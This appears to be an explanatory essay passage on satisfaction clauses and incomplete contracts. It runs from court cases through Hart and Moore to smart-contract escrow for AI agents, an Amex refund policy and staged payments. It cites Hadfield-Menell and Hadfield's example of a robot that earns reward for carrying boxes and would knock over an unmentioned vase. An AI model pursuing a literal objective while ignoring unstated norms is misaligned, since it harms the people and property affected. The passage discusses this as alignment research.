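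When a contract makes payment depend on the client's satisfaction, courts distinguish between personal taste and qualities that others can assess. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), an artist agreed to make a portrait of a man's dead daughter, which the man need not accept unless he was perfectly satisfied with it. He disliked it, and the Michigan court did not make him pay. In *Morin v. Baystone* (1983), a representative of General Motors rejected a factory's aluminium walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight. Because this was an ordinary factory wall, the federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable buyer would have been satisfied, and the builder won.

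American courts generally prefer to judge satisfaction by a reasonable person's standard when they can. Even a client with a right to personal satisfaction can refuse the work only if honestly dissatisfied, not just to avoid paying. An ERC-8183 client that acts as its own evaluator has the same freedom to refuse, but the smart contract can't check whether its dissatisfaction is honest. The provider may still have a legal claim after the smart contract refunds the money. To pursue it, the provider would have to find out who is behind the client's address and spend more than $50 on a lawyer.

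### Qualities that nobody can prove

Economists have a more general explanation for why no list of criteria settles every dispute. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, analyses deals in which both parties can observe something they can't prove to a court. The ticket client and the provider may both know that the queue report is lazy, but an outsider who has never seen the door would struggle to prove it, so a contract promising "$50 for a thorough report" would be hard to enforce. The parties also can't foresee everything that might matter, so their contract will have gaps.

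Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), where they compare an AI system's stated objective with an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase that nobody mentioned stands in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase anyway, because custom, law and common sense fill the gaps in the worker's instructions, but the robot has only the reward to guide it. They conclude that better objectives won't be enough, and that AI systems also need to learn and follow the unwritten rules that people rely on.

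A judge can fill such gaps after the fact if the rules allow it. Shi and Joo propose that each deployment of their system publish a policy on whether verifiers should put the intent of a task above its literal wording. A smart contract that only compares marks can't fill the gaps, but it can record which judge the two sides agreed on.

Companies that promise refunds tend to exclude claims they can't verify. American Express plans to cover its customers when a registered AI agent buys the wrong thing, provided the customer approved the instructions in advance. The company may refuse claims based on subjective wishes such as "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). In October 2026, its system for recording such instructions had no live users yet.

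When neither side can prove quality, they can reduce how much money depends on each verdict. If the ticket client splits the $50 report into five $10 stages and dishonestly refuses to pay for one, the provider can stop work and lose only $10. The client can likewise stop after one bad stage. This takes five evaluations instead of one, and it works only if the early stages are useful enough to judge.
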